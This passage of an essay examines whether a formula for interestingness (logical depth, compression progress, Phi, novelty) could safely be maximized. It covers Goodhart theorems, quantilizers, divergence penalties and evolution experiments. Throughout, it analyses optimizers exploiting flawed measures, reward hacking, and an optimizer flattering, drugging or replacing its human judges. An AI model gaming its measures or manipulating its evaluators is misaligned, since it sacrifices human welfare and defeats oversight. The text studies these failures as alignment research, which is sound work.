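*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a more alarming conclusion from stronger assumptions. It assumes that a state of the world has several attributes, that people want more of each, and that every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources. The optimizer receives a measure that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

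If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute that the measure ignores is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the optimizer could raise its score by lowering an ignored attribute a little more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimization eventually pushes worth below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for every level of worth, the set of feasible states that reach that level is bounded and includes its edges.

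For example, let a and b be the percentages of all matter that go to computation and to people, and let worth be ln a + ln b. An even split is worth 7.8. If the measure counts only a, the optimizer keeps shifting matter from people to computation. Worth falls to 4.6 when people have 1 percent and to about 0 when they have 0.01 percent, and it keeps falling as their share shrinks.

The theorem seems to apply to logical depth, compression progress and epiplexity, because they contain no term for anyone's welfare. A maximizer of such a measure will accept any gain, however small, so Musk's remark that human bodies would make only a minuscule number of extra robots doesn't show that people would be safe. His argument would work if the measure gave people enough weight of their own, because the theorem covers only attributes that the measure ignores.

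A commenter on the forum post found the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because in reality many changes improve several things at once. That is fair while such changes remain available, but a strong optimizer would presumably make them early, and any further gain would then have to make something else worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two repairs. One is to forbid the optimizer to change any attribute that the measure leaves out. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but someone has to identify all the omitted attributes, which are numerous and partly unknown. The other is to let people revise the measure as the world changes, so that it always covers what they currently care about most. This works if the optimizer wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with people's reactions, and does not interfere with the revisions. In their model, combining the two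 repairs leads to the best possible state.

### Does depth have heavy-tailed error?

No theorem establishes which kind of error a formula for interesting structure has. For logical depth, there is at least an argument that the error is heavy-tailed, because pointless computation has no natural ceiling. Suppose objects are generated by running random programs. A program that hashes 2^k times between the outputs it keeps has to contain the number k. Going from 2^40 to 2^80 rounds makes the object about a trillion times deeper but the program only one or two bits longer, so the deeper object is at most about four times as rare. Under the 1/x³ rule, it would be 2^120 times as rare. Even the logarithm of the depth has a heavy tail here. If real worth does not grow similarly, pointless computations will get the most extreme scores.

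This inference could fail in several ways. Worth may also have a heavy tail. For example, a civilization that lasts a million times as long might be a million times as valuable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the known cases by noting that optimization remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. It is also doubtful that the error is independent of worth. One commenter on the forum post considered this implausible, because a measure that works well in ordinary domains may be unrelated to real worth in others. If the error does depend on worth, the outcome could be better or worse.

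The source of the objects also matters, because long worthless computations are rare among things that people make for their own purposes. The slow growth law and the limits of physics also cap the tail, but hash chains come very close to that cap.

### Capping the score

Capping a measure prevents extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic result, and game-playing systems have long trained on score changes clipped to between −1 and 1. If depth counts only up to 10^14 steps, an optimizer that has reached this depth cannot raise its score by converting more of the world into computation, which makes it substantially safer.

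The cap does not make the optimizer choose anything good. At ten million rounds a second, a hash chain reaches 10^14 steps in about four months, which is enough to tie with every valuable object above the cap. The optimizer will then probably build whichever object takes the fewest resources. A smooth curve that approaches a maximum without reaching it is no better, because it keeps the objects in the same order, so a pure maximizer still picks the one it would have picked with no cap.

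Caps also discard real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limits. A capped measure of interesting structure would similarly give a great discovery and a good one the same score if both reached the cap.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Another proposal is to keep the score but weaken the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which takes some ordinary distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

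A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the ordinary distribution. Its average harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the ordinary distribution if it samples from the top 10 percent, and at most 100 times if it samples from the top 1 percent. Taylor proves that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

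Suppose one in a million of the things people make is a worthless computation that outscores everything else. A maximizer picks one every time. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent picks one only 1 time in 10,000. The rest of the time, it picks something people might have made that scores better than 99 percent of their work. A quantilizer that samples from the top millionth picks a worthless computation every time, just as the maximizer does.

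*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related bound for an agent that visits all available states and then settles in a random one with a high observed reward. If 1 percent of the states display false rewards, the agent's long-run average loss is at most 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, given a suitable threshold for what counts as high. The method depends on real high scorers outnumbering false ones, which is almost certainly not the case among the outputs of random programs.

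The guarantee also weakens with repetition. A thousand choices with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each add up to a risk of almost 10 percent, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *When to use quantilization* defends the method on the assumption that designers may forget some failures but will not overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. That assumption is plausible for human behaviour, but it doesn't help with objects unlike anything people make. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one participant in an exchange in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

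### Staying close to familiar objects

Developers of language models commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model departs too far from the original. They reason that a judge is most reliable on material like the examples it learned from, and that strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare among those examples, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities.

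Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty fails if the original model's scores have a heavy tail. Under the 1/x³ rule, the original model scores above a million once in 10^18 outputs. Suppose training raises this to once in 10,000 and changes nothing else. The average score rises by about 100 or more, while the KL divergence is only 0.003, the same as between a coin that lands heads 54 percent of the time and a fair one. The new model therefore incurs little penalty and has a much higher average score, but it is almost never better than the old one.

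*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. This divergence is 0.006 for the biased coin and about ten billion for the exploit, so the penalty blocks the exploit. The paper proves that if the measure correlates with true reward under the original policy, the score minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the real improvement. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. In tests that included traffic control, blood glucose regulation and language models, this method achieved higher true reward than the usual penalty.

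The drawback is that the new policy cannot make anything vastly more likely than it was before. One of the forum post's authors expects the method to be useful mainly when the original policy is already very capable. The drawback seems especially serious for a measure of interestingness, which is appealing largely because it might find things nobody would have thought of.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of capability. In its model, a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless people specify its goal with an astronomical number of bits. With any smaller number of bits, the optimizer can still improve on the present state if its capability is limited to the right level. A short formula could therefore be useful for guiding a weak optimizer but disastrous if a strong one maximized it.

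### Combining several criteria

If different criteria make different mistakes, their average should be more accurate than any one alone. In the normal model, if four criteria have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their average error has a variance of 1/4. An average score of 10 then has an expected value of 8, compared with 5 for the same score on a single criterion. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining measures as a direction for future research.

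Averaging helps much less when errors have heavy tails, because one enormous error can raise the average by itself. Taking the lowest of the four scores is safer. If each error independently exceeds x with probability 1/x³, all four exceed it with probability 1/x¹², which is far rarer but still a heavy tail. However, this rule also rejects a valuable object if any one criterion wrongly gives it a low score.

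Both calculations require errors that are independent across criteria. Manheim and Garrabrant expect several measures together to behave much like a single one. An optimizer can also make the errors coincide by putting several of the earlier constructions into one file.

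## Arguments about whether any formula could define the interesting

Theorems about imperfect measures depend on the kind of error a formula makes, so they can't rule out a formula that nobody has written yet. Two broader arguments are meant to rule out such formulas too. One is that human values contain too much information to fit into a short formula. The other is that beauty may resemble certain sets in mathematical logic that no mechanical procedure can list completely. Defenders of formulas can answer by accepting whatever scores highest as a discovery, even if it seems strange, or by making the formula refer to people.

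### Too much information for a short formula

*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky compares compressing human morality into a simple goal with compressing a large computer file down to 10 bits. Almost no large file can be compressed that far, by the counting argument for random strings. But human values might not resemble a typical large file, and nobody has measured their Kolmogorov complexity.

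Yudkowsky states the claim more exactly in *Complexity of value*. If an AI must act well "without further looking at humans", its goal must be complete when it is built and contain a large amount of data. An AI with a simple goal would not do acceptable things. The argument requires both that people value many things that do not reduce to one another and that a strong optimizer gives up whatever its goal leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports the second premise, under its own assumptions.

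Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, defends the premise about values with a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes happiness, knowledge, beauty, freedom, and adventure and novelty. An agent that valued freedom only because free people are happier would give it up for a better source of happiness, such as a vast number of brains set to maximum pleasure. The same argument applies to interestingness. Free people probably make more interesting things than prisoners do, but a machine that maximized logical depth would produce hash chains instead of supporting either group.

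The claim goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very capable AI could pursue almost any goal, such as making paperclips. *Complexity of value* points out that this thesis doesn't settle whether a good goal is hard to write down. If the description of a good goal were hardly longer than that of making diamonds, building a good AI might not be especially difficult.

Some of the complexity in human behaviour has nothing to do with values, which weakens the argument. A full description of a person with Tourette syndrome might include a tendency to curse at random, which that person may not value. People's values might also turn out simpler after long reflection.

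A more serious gap is that an optimizer only needs a formula whose top scorer is good, not one that reproduces all human preferences. Here a calculation partly supports Yudkowsky. If a computable formula of 1,000 bits is applied to every string of a million bits, the top scorer can be described by the formula, the length and an instruction to search for the highest score. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore little more than 1,000 bits. A short novel of 125,000 characters fits in a million bits, but its complexity is about 100,000 bits, because English text carries roughly one bit of information per character. The formula could therefore never put such a novel alone at the top.

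The calculation does not cover formulas that no computer can evaluate, such as Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for random strings. It also assumes that the optimizer starts from nothing, whereas a real machine would start in a world full of detail. The instruction to leave everything as it is is short, but the result would be as complex as the present world. A short goal can therefore have a complex outcome if it draws on information that already exists.

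### Complex values and simple outcomes

Wei Dai argues in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that complex values don't always lead to a complex future. Dai imagines an alien with all the values of an ordinary person and one much stronger desire, to fill the universe with orgasmium, meaning matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The alien's values are as complex as anyone's, but a superintelligence that carried them out would leave a rather simple universe. The example is an objection to one argument for having a machine maximize complexity, which assumes that a good future must be complex because human values are.

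One could object that filling a universe with anything would take elaborate technology. But that technology would only be a means, and few people value complicated machinery for its own sake.

In ordinary cases, people sometimes prefer the simpler outcome. Hardly anyone wants smallpox back, for example, even though the virus's genome was the product of a long evolution and was therefore deep in Bennett's sense.

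A complex result also doesn't imply a complex goal. The goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few lines but leads to enormously complicated play, and natural selection produced the diversity of life without any complex goal. An intricate result is therefore no evidence that the process behind it captured human values. Dai's distinction doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, but it removes one reason to think a measure of complexity would be a good substitute for those values.

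### Beauty and productive sets

In 1952 the logician John Myhill suggested a limit on formulas that has nothing to do with their length. He sorted ideas into three classes:

- An effective idea has a mechanical test that settles every case, as there is for whether a number is even.
- A constructive idea has a procedure that lists every instance, but no test that settles every case. Halting programs are an example.
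- A prospective idea has neither a test nor a complete list.

Myhill thought that beauty was prospective. On this view, nobody can guarantee that they will recognize beauty, and no school of art could produce everything beautiful while excluding everything ugly. Vaclav Benes criticized the proposal in 1953, and Myhill replied in 1954. The review *John Myhill. Some philosophical implications of mathematical logic* (1957) covers all three papers.

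Productive sets make the idea precise. A set P of whole numbers is productive if there is a computable function f such that, whenever program number e lists only members of P, f(e) is a member of P that the program does not list.

For example, suppose every program has a number, and let P be the set of numbers of programs that run forever when given their own number as input. Say that a program lists the inputs on which it halts, and suppose program 17 lists only members of P. If program 17 halted on input 17, it would list 17, so 17 would be in P. But then program 17 would run forever on 17, a contradiction. So program 17 must run forever on 17, which means that 17 is in P but program 17 does not list it.

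A programmer can write a new program that also lists 17, but the new program has its own number, perhaps 58, which it does not list. In this example f(e) is e. Gödel's incompleteness theorem has the same structure. Given any mechanical system that proves only truths of arithmetic, a procedure can construct a truth that the system does not prove.

The function f, which finds the missing truth, is itself mechanical, so it does not show that human minds can do what no machine can. People sometimes draw that conclusion on the grounds that a person can always see the missing truth. In *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, Case reduces many such arguments to "I know an algorithm; therefore, I'm not a machine." If beauty were productive in the strict sense, a machine could find a beautiful object that any given school of art had missed, which is nearly the opposite of saying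 that only a human mind could. Case also quotes Myhill's 1952 view that the theorems of Gödel and Church are psychological laws, and recalls that Myhill later no longer favoured the idea that people are essentially algorithmic.

For beauty, this remains an analogy, because a proof would need an exact definition of the set of beautiful things and a function that finds the missing cases, and nobody has either. The theorem also concerns infinite sets, whereas there are only finitely many files of up to a gigabyte. A table with a verdict on each file would be a complete criterion, although nobody could ever write it down. A complete formula is therefore logically possible for objects of limited size, and the remaining question is how long it has to be.

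A similar claim arose in typography after the computer scientist Donald Knuth designed Meta-Font, a system that generates letters from a few dozen parameters. *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (Hofstadter, 1982) draws on mathematical logic to argue that no set of parameters could capture the essence of a category such as the letter A. *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve* (Zender, 2026), an introduction to a reprint, quotes Hofstadter's claim that some possibilities will be left out however many parameters a designer adds.

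Lacker (2022), in *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later*, observes that letter recognition later became one of the first tasks that modern neural networks did well. Networks with millions of parameters succeeded where a few dozen knobs had not. Hofstadter may still be right about completeness, since the networks surely miss some strange letter A that a person would recognize, but a system can miss many cases and still read handwriting.

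### Incomplete and exploitable criteria

A criterion is incomplete if it gives a low score to something valuable, and exploitable if a worthless object gets the top score. A criterion can have either flaw without the other. Arguments from logic concern incompleteness, but an optimizer causes trouble when a criterion is exploitable.

| | Not exploitable | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Incomplete** | 1 point for an exact copy of one Shakespeare sonnet, 0 for anything else | Logical depth, which ranks hash chains high and a sonnet low because a sonnet is so short |
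| **Complete** | A perfect judge of worth | A perfect judge of worth, except that one hash chain scores higher than everything else |

A program that correctly lists members of a productive set misses some members, but everything it lists belongs to the set. Its incompleteness is harmless in the same way as the sonnet formula's, because an optimizer that had to choose from the list could not choose an item outside the set.

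This protection covers only the property that the list is about. A sound proof checker accepts no false theorems, but a machine that earned a point for every theorem could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on without end, and hardly any of these theorems would be worth reading.

The sonnet formula also refutes the strongest conclusion, that every formula gives its highest score to something worthless. So no procedure could take an arbitrary formula and return a worthless object that maximizes it, in the way that f returns a missing member of P. Anyone who argues that formulas fail in general has to specify which formulas they mean.

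It is natural to restrict the pessimistic claim to short formulas that apply to all kinds of objects and contain nothing borrowed from people. This excludes the sonnet formula, because all its merit comes from some 600 characters that Shakespeare wrote, and it is no help in writing anything else. The restricted claim is plausible and fits the constructions for depth and compression progress, but nobody has proved it.

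### Accepting the strange answer

Anyone who calls a formula exploitable is judging that its highest-scoring object is worthless, and a defender of the formula can reject that judgement. If the formula has enough support, perhaps the object really is interesting, even though it seems strange.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi took this position on integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies the amount of consciousness in a physical system with a number called Φ (phi). Φ is meant to measure how much information the system integrates beyond what its parts handle separately. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simplified definition:

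1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Feed random values into A, keep B's inputs fixed, and count how many bits of variation appear in B's outputs.
3. Do the same in the other direction and add the two results.
4. Repeat for every possible division. Φ is the total for the division where the parts depend on each other least, relative to the size of the smaller part.

Two separate brains, taken together as one system, have a Φ of about zero, because a division between them leaves almost no dependence.

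Aaronson then described a system with an enormous Φ that does nothing except arithmetic. It stores n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p, every large group of outputs depends on every large group of inputs. After a small adjustment to break a tie between ways of splitting the system, Φ is (n/2) × log₂ p bits, half the information the system holds. CD and DVD players use closely related arithmetic to correct reading errors. With about 10^14 numbers, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible Φ for the human brain.

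Tononi replied with a 14-page essay that accepted the result and strengthened it. He argued that the polynomial was unnecessary, since a flat square grid of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, would also be conscious. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* had calculated in 2008 that a grid with n gates on each side integrates n bits, so the amount grows without limit as the grid gets larger. A single row of gates integrates only a small, fixed amount, however long it is.

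Tononi's case rested partly on what IIT explains. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) start from five features of experience they consider self-evident, such as its unity, and derive requirements for the physical systems that can have it. They also cite the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Patients who lose most of it have trouble speaking and walking but do not report any loss of consciousness. IIT can explain this, because the cerebellum's modules have few connections to one another and so should integrate little information. Common sense once held that the Sun went round the Earth, and in Tononi's view theories should be tested against facts like those about the cerebellum, not against common sense about grids.

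In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson answers Tononi by comparing a measure of consciousness to a thermometer. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, nobody would call it a discovery about heat, because clear cases like these give the word "heat" its meaning. The clear cases for consciousness include awake people, who are conscious, and walls, which are not. Aaronson also finds Tononi's use of the cerebellum inconsistent. Nobody has checked whether the cerebellum has a separate consciousness, so Tononi was relying there on the kind of judgement that he dismissed for the grid.

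Tononi tried to make the grid's consciousness seem natural by describing the experience of looking at a blank wall. He argued that a person who stares at one is immediately aware of countless places, with their distances and directions, and that something physical must account for these relations. Aaronson replied that a rope also looks like an ordered series of places, yet IIT assigns almost no consciousness to a row of gates.

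The philosopher David Chalmers commented that a theory of consciousness should be correct, which is not the same as matching intuitions. He added that introspection or the simplicity of the theory's principles might outweigh intuitions about grids. In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) doubted that IIT had earned so much trust. He invented a deliberately trivial rival that equates consciousness with information travelling in loops, and showed that it explains the cerebellum and split-brain patients as well as IIT does.

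Later work has made the claims about grids more specific. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, argue that grid-like networks account for the feeling of extended space. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (January 2026) derives a test from this account. People may experience less space at the eye's blind spot because less visual cortex corresponds to it. A positive result would support IIT's account of human vision, but it could not show that a bare grid feels anything. Aaronson (2019) remarks in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that no independent meter for consciousness exists to calibrate such predictions.

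### Would the same reply work for interestingness?

A defender of logical depth could respond as Tononi did and say that hash chains really are interesting. This reply is harder to defend than the one about consciousness, because a grid might have experiences that nobody can observe, while a hash chain has no such hidden property and anyone can learn exactly how it works. If people understand it completely and still find it uninteresting, it is unclear what further fact would make it interesting.

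Someone who believes that value is independent of any mind could still insist that depth measures it. But Bennett's case for depth as a measure of good rests on how well it matches our judgements about things like books and species. If those judgements count in favour of depth, our judgement about hash chains must count against it. Tononi's use of the cerebellum had the same problem.

A definition could have better support if several independent attempts at it turned out to be equivalent, as happened with computability. A commenter on Aaronson's second post suggested this test, and Aaronson agreed, conceding that neither Φ nor the existing measures of complexity pass it. The constructions confirm this for measures of structure, since a hash chain scores high on depth and low on compression progress.

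Aaronson ended the exchange by proposing two terms, "paradigm-case consciousness" and "IIT consciousness". Using separate terms also suits logical depth well. A hash chain is evidence of a long computation, so Bennett's definition works, and the only mistake is treating depth as a synonym for worth.

Another compromise keeps the formula as one requirement among several. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson reports that Virgil Griffith, who wrote a doctoral thesis under Koch, agreed that a high Φ may be necessary for consciousness but isn't sufficient. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* uses the same idea to answer the objection about grids. This can rescue a theory, but it doesn't help when the formula is a goal, because even if everything interesting had to be deep, a machine that maximized depth would have no reason to meet the other requirements.

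The fault may also lie in the formula rather than the idea behind it. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, argues that Φ mismeasures integration, which leaves room for a better measure of it. Similarly, hash chains might show only that running time is a poor measure of organization. Anyone who defends the idea this way still has to produce the better measure.

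### Formulas that mention people

The LessWrong proposer who wanted to maximize g(u) answered the compression argument by saying that the formula includes h, the record of humanity, which would contain human values somewhere. Recording everything that might matter also seemed easier to the proposer than defining what is essential about humanity.

The record may well contain enough information, but the formula also needs a step to find the values in it and act on them. A recording of a trial contains the verdict, but measuring how long the recording takes to compute does not enforce the verdict. One commenter on the post feared that g would leave people drugged in pods while screens fed them selected information about the universe. The proposer replied that human choices are among the most complex things people do, so a machine that sought depth would preserve freedom. That reply relies on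 depth to pick out what matters in h, but depth cannot do this because a frozen copy of h already scores about as high as g allows.

Replacing the reference in a formula is a simple way to test how much the outcome depends on it. If h described an ant colony, a machine that maximized g would guard the ants just as carefully, so what the machine protects depends almost entirely on h. The same is true of the weights that Looks added to compression progress, which could favour licence plates as easily as faces. In Schmidhuber's unweighted formula, by contrast, the reference is an observer, who could be a person or a robot. A revealed key would produce a huge reward for either, so that reference does too little to protect anyone.

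A more direct approach is to let people judge the objects. The score of x could be the share of a panel that would still find x worthwhile after studying it for a year. Aaronson considered a similar approach to consciousness. A program that could converse indistinguishably from a person, and so pass the Turing test, could also imitate a person's verdicts about which systems are conscious. Its verdicts would agree with common sense by design, but he thought the program would be unsatisfactory as a theory because nobody could write it down in a few bits. Another commenter said tidy definitions keep failing because a "hodge-podge of a set" cannot be identical to a neat one.

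The length of a formula matters less to someone who wants a good outcome more than an explanation. A simulated panel is still a formal criterion, because a computer could in principle calculate the score. But it is no longer a criterion of structure, because the same string would score differently if the panel's tastes changed. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to the panel, since it covers only an AI that stops looking at humans. A few bits can point to the panel, which supplies the remaining information. A model trained on human judgements is a practical approximation of such a panel.

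A definition that refers to people creates new ways to cheat. The depth of a hash chain doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a machine that needs the approval of living judges can flatter, drug or replace them. Simulating the panel as it was on a fixed date removes the reason to interfere with living people. The panel's tastes would then stay fixed, so it might reject great work in a style that nobody had yet learned to appreciate. People could probably tolerate a criterion that was incomplete in this way, but it would be exploitable if any worthless text could persuade the whole panel to approve it.

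## Experiments: simulated evolution and discovery programs

Since the 1980s, researchers have run search programs that maximize scores defined by written formulas for beauty, novelty or usefulness. They have also built simulated worlds to pass statistical tests for endless creativity. All of these searches were weak compared with a very capable AI, yet some still scored well without producing what their designers wanted.

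### Images evolved under aesthetic formulas

An evolutionary art program starts with random images, keeps the best ones, and makes new images by combining and altering the expressions that generated them. In many such programs, a person decides which images are best. In place of that person, den Heijer and Eiben (2010), in *Comparing Aesthetic Measures for Evolutionary Art*, used four formulas:

- Machado and Cardoso's formula divides an image's visual complexity by the effort of processing it. The complexity is the error that JPEG compression introduces, divided by the compression ratio. The effort comes from a second method, fractal compression. High scorers look complicated but have a simple description.
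- Ross and Ralph's formula rewards images whose colour changes follow a bell curve, as those in many paintings do.
- The third formula uses the fractal dimension d, which measures how densely a pattern's fine detail fills the page. People in an earlier study preferred images with a d of about 1.35, so the score peaks there.
- The fourth is the average of the other three.

The third formula was published as max(0, 1 − |1.35 − d|). According to the paper, it gives a positive score only if d is between 1.1 and 1.6. That range would require multiplying the difference by 4, and the many zeros in the results suggest that the program did this or something similar.

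Each image came from an expression that calculated a number for every pixel from its coordinates, and a colour table that turned the numbers into colours. The expressions could use arithmetic, trigonometry, random noise and two fractals, the Mandelbrot and Julia sets. For each formula, den Heijer and Eiben ran ten searches, each with 200 images and 10 generations. They kept the five best images from each search and picked nine of the fifty by hand.

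The four formulas produced recognizably different styles. Machado and Cardoso's led to simple shapes, often in primary colours, that resembled 1960s pop art. Ross and Ralph's led to abstract images with smooth colour progressions, like the textures used in computer graphics. The searches for the right fractal dimension tended to use the ready-made Mandelbrot and Julia functions. The fourth formula, the average of the other three, produced images much like Ross and Ralph's, because their formula gives higher scores than the other two and so dominates the average.

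Den Heijer and Eiben then scored each set of fifty images with all four formulas.

| Images evolved for | Machado–Cardoso score | Ross–Ralph score | Fractal score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machado–Cardoso | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Ross–Ralph | 0.035 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Average of the three | 0.049 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.081 |

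The formulas agree very little. Images evolved for any formula other than fractal dimension got a fractal score of zero, and den Heijer and Eiben concluded that fractal dimension was unsuitable as a universal measure of beauty. In a second study that year, they added an analysis of image statistics and again found that some formulas give high scores to only a narrow range of images.

The last column shows how weak the search was. Images evolved for Ross and Ralph's formula alone have an average score of 0.199, while those evolved for the average itself score only 0.081. The search for a high average therefore missed better images that could be found, so the experiment shows little about what the highest-scoring images would look like.

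The experiment's design also makes the results look more varied than harder optimization would have. In earlier trials, populations of this size usually converged on one or two images and their near copies, so den Heijer and Eiben stopped after ten generations. Some searches still ended with five almost identical images, so they picked the nine images by hand. Nobody asked viewers whether the images were beautiful, so the study shows that the formulas disagree with one another but not how far each departs from human taste. Ekárt, Sharma and Chalakov began to address this in *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art* by observing which images people select and choosing the formulas accordingly.

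### Novelty search

In 2008, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which ignores quality and rewards each candidate for behaving differently from the others. The score of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

novelty(x) = (d(x, y₁) + … + d(x, yₖ)) / k.

The comparison covers the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel in their time.

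Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze, using a robot's final position as its behaviour. The maze had dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded robots for ending up near the goal usually got stuck in them, and solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40, because once robots had explored the dead ends, they could score only by ending up somewhere new.

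When Lehman and Stanley opened part of the outer wall, novelty search reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 of 100 for the ordinary search. A robot could now drive out into empty space, where there were endlessly many places no robot had stopped before. Novelty search had worked in the closed maze because the walls ruled out most of the pointless ways to be new.

A stronger optimizer is less constrained, so it can produce novelty in more ways, and most of them are probably like the empty space outside the maze. Lehman and Stanley did not regard novelty search as a complete answer. *Open-endedness*, an essay they later wrote with Lisa Soros for O'Reilly, concludes that no algorithm yet shows even a hint of the creative potential of natural evolution.

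### A statistical test for endless evolution

A central problem in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in simulation, is that simulated evolution tends to stall. In Tierra, a well-known early system, short programs copy themselves and compete for computer memory. Taylor (2020) recalls in *The Importance of Open-Endedness* that Tierra produced complex and varied programs at first but no significant innovations later. Such results led researchers to look for open-ended evolution, which produces new things indefinitely.

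Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a way to detect it. An observer first chooses what to count, such as genotypes or families of species, and calls these the components. A component's activity is its age, the number of time steps it has existed. Three statistics follow:

- Diversity is the number of components that exist at a given time.
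- Mean activity is their average age.
- New activity is the combined age of the components that have just become old enough to count as useful, divided by the diversity.

Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" alongside each simulation to decide what age is old enough. The shadow copies the timing of every birth and death but selects at random which individuals reproduce and which die, so nothing in it survives by being useful. A component that lasts longer than is typical in the shadow has probably survived because it is useful.

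Evolution counts as unbounded, or class 3, if new activity stays above zero and total activity (the sum of all the ages) grows without limit, meaning that its highest value so far keeps rising at least in proportion to time. In class 2, new activity continues but total activity is bounded, and in class 1 there is no useful activity.

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to two fossil databases, one with 7,111 families of all kinds and one with 3,358 families of marine animals. Both fell into class 3. They also tested Echo, a simulation by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. They varied three of its settings across their full workable range, and Echo never got beyond class 2.

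They acknowledged two weaknesses. More recent fossils are easier to find, which makes diversity appear to grow. The observer also has to choose the components in advance, so the statistics may miss an entirely new kind of thing. Even so, they called creating an artificial class 3 system one of the field's highest priorities and offered their classes as an objective test of success, which made the measure a target.

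### Simple systems that pass

Carlo Maley, then at the University of New Mexico, took up the challenge within a year. His paper *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* describes four deliberately simple models. Each is a grid of 256 by 256 cells in which every species is a string of 32 bits, and each run stops when species fill half the grid.

1. Species spread into empty neighbouring cells and flip one random bit each time. Diversity rises steeply, but there is no selection.
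2. The species least like its neighbours wins each contested cell. Diversity still grows, but new activity seems to decline towards zero.
3. The species are parasites, and each cell contains a host with a fixed string of bits. The parasite that matches the host's string better takes the cell. Diversity and mean activity grow without limit, and new activity is positive.
4. The hosts evolve too and do better the less they match their parasites. Diversity grows, mean activity is bounded and new activity is positive, which is the same pattern as in the fossils.

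Maley claimed that the third and fourth models pass, and called this an "underwhelming success" because nobody would accept them as open-ended evolution. In the third model, 32-bit strings merely come to resemble other 32-bit strings.

Channon disputes the claim in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, pointing out that the third model has less new activity than its shadow and the fourth has lower mean activity than its shadow. Maley had extrapolated that the third model would eventually overtake its shadow. He had also examined both models only while the grid was filling up, arguing that life on Earth is also still in its growth phase. Channon's objections are sound under the rules of the test, but they do not affect Maley's broader point, because the statistics depend on how long things last and not on what they are.

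Maley suggested three improvements. A revised measure of new activity would count components that spread unusually fast while still young, since a better mutation may soon replace a useful one. Niches should arise from the organisms, not from a grid that the programmer supplies. The complexity of the most complex organism should keep growing along with diversity, although Maley had no measure of complexity to recommend.

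Arend Hintze's 2019 model shows why that last requirement is hard to state. Each agent follows a genome of instructions to go left, right or forward across a grid. It earns points for every square it crosses, and a square is worth less the more other agents cross it. Hintze measured complexity by the size of the genome after compression with zlib, and diversity by the number of edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another. Both grew exponentially. Hintze argued that the model met all the published requirements for open-ended evolution, although its wandering agents were unimpressive. He also argued that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity.

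The choice of zlib explains part of this result. A random sequence drawn from three possible instructions cannot be compressed below about 1.6 bits per instruction, so a longer random walk always counts as more complex. Kolmogorov complexity has the same flaw.

Taylor disputes that the model met every requirement and argues that reaching some level of complexity is a different goal from innovating indefinitely. Hintze's agents can explore a fixed set of possible paths but can't discover anything that opens up a new set, because each gene always encodes the same move. In a simulation with realistic physics, a gene might specify the shape of a limb, and the limb's uses would depend on the world around it. It is reasonable to require that possibilities keep expanding, but this gives the designer another property to supply, and a system that has it may still produce nothing worth having.

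One artificial chemistry uses a hash function to assign a fitness score to any combination of molecules, whatever its size. The scores are arbitrary, so evolution can have an ever larger space of combinations to explore without those combinations meaning much.

### Geb, a system that passed

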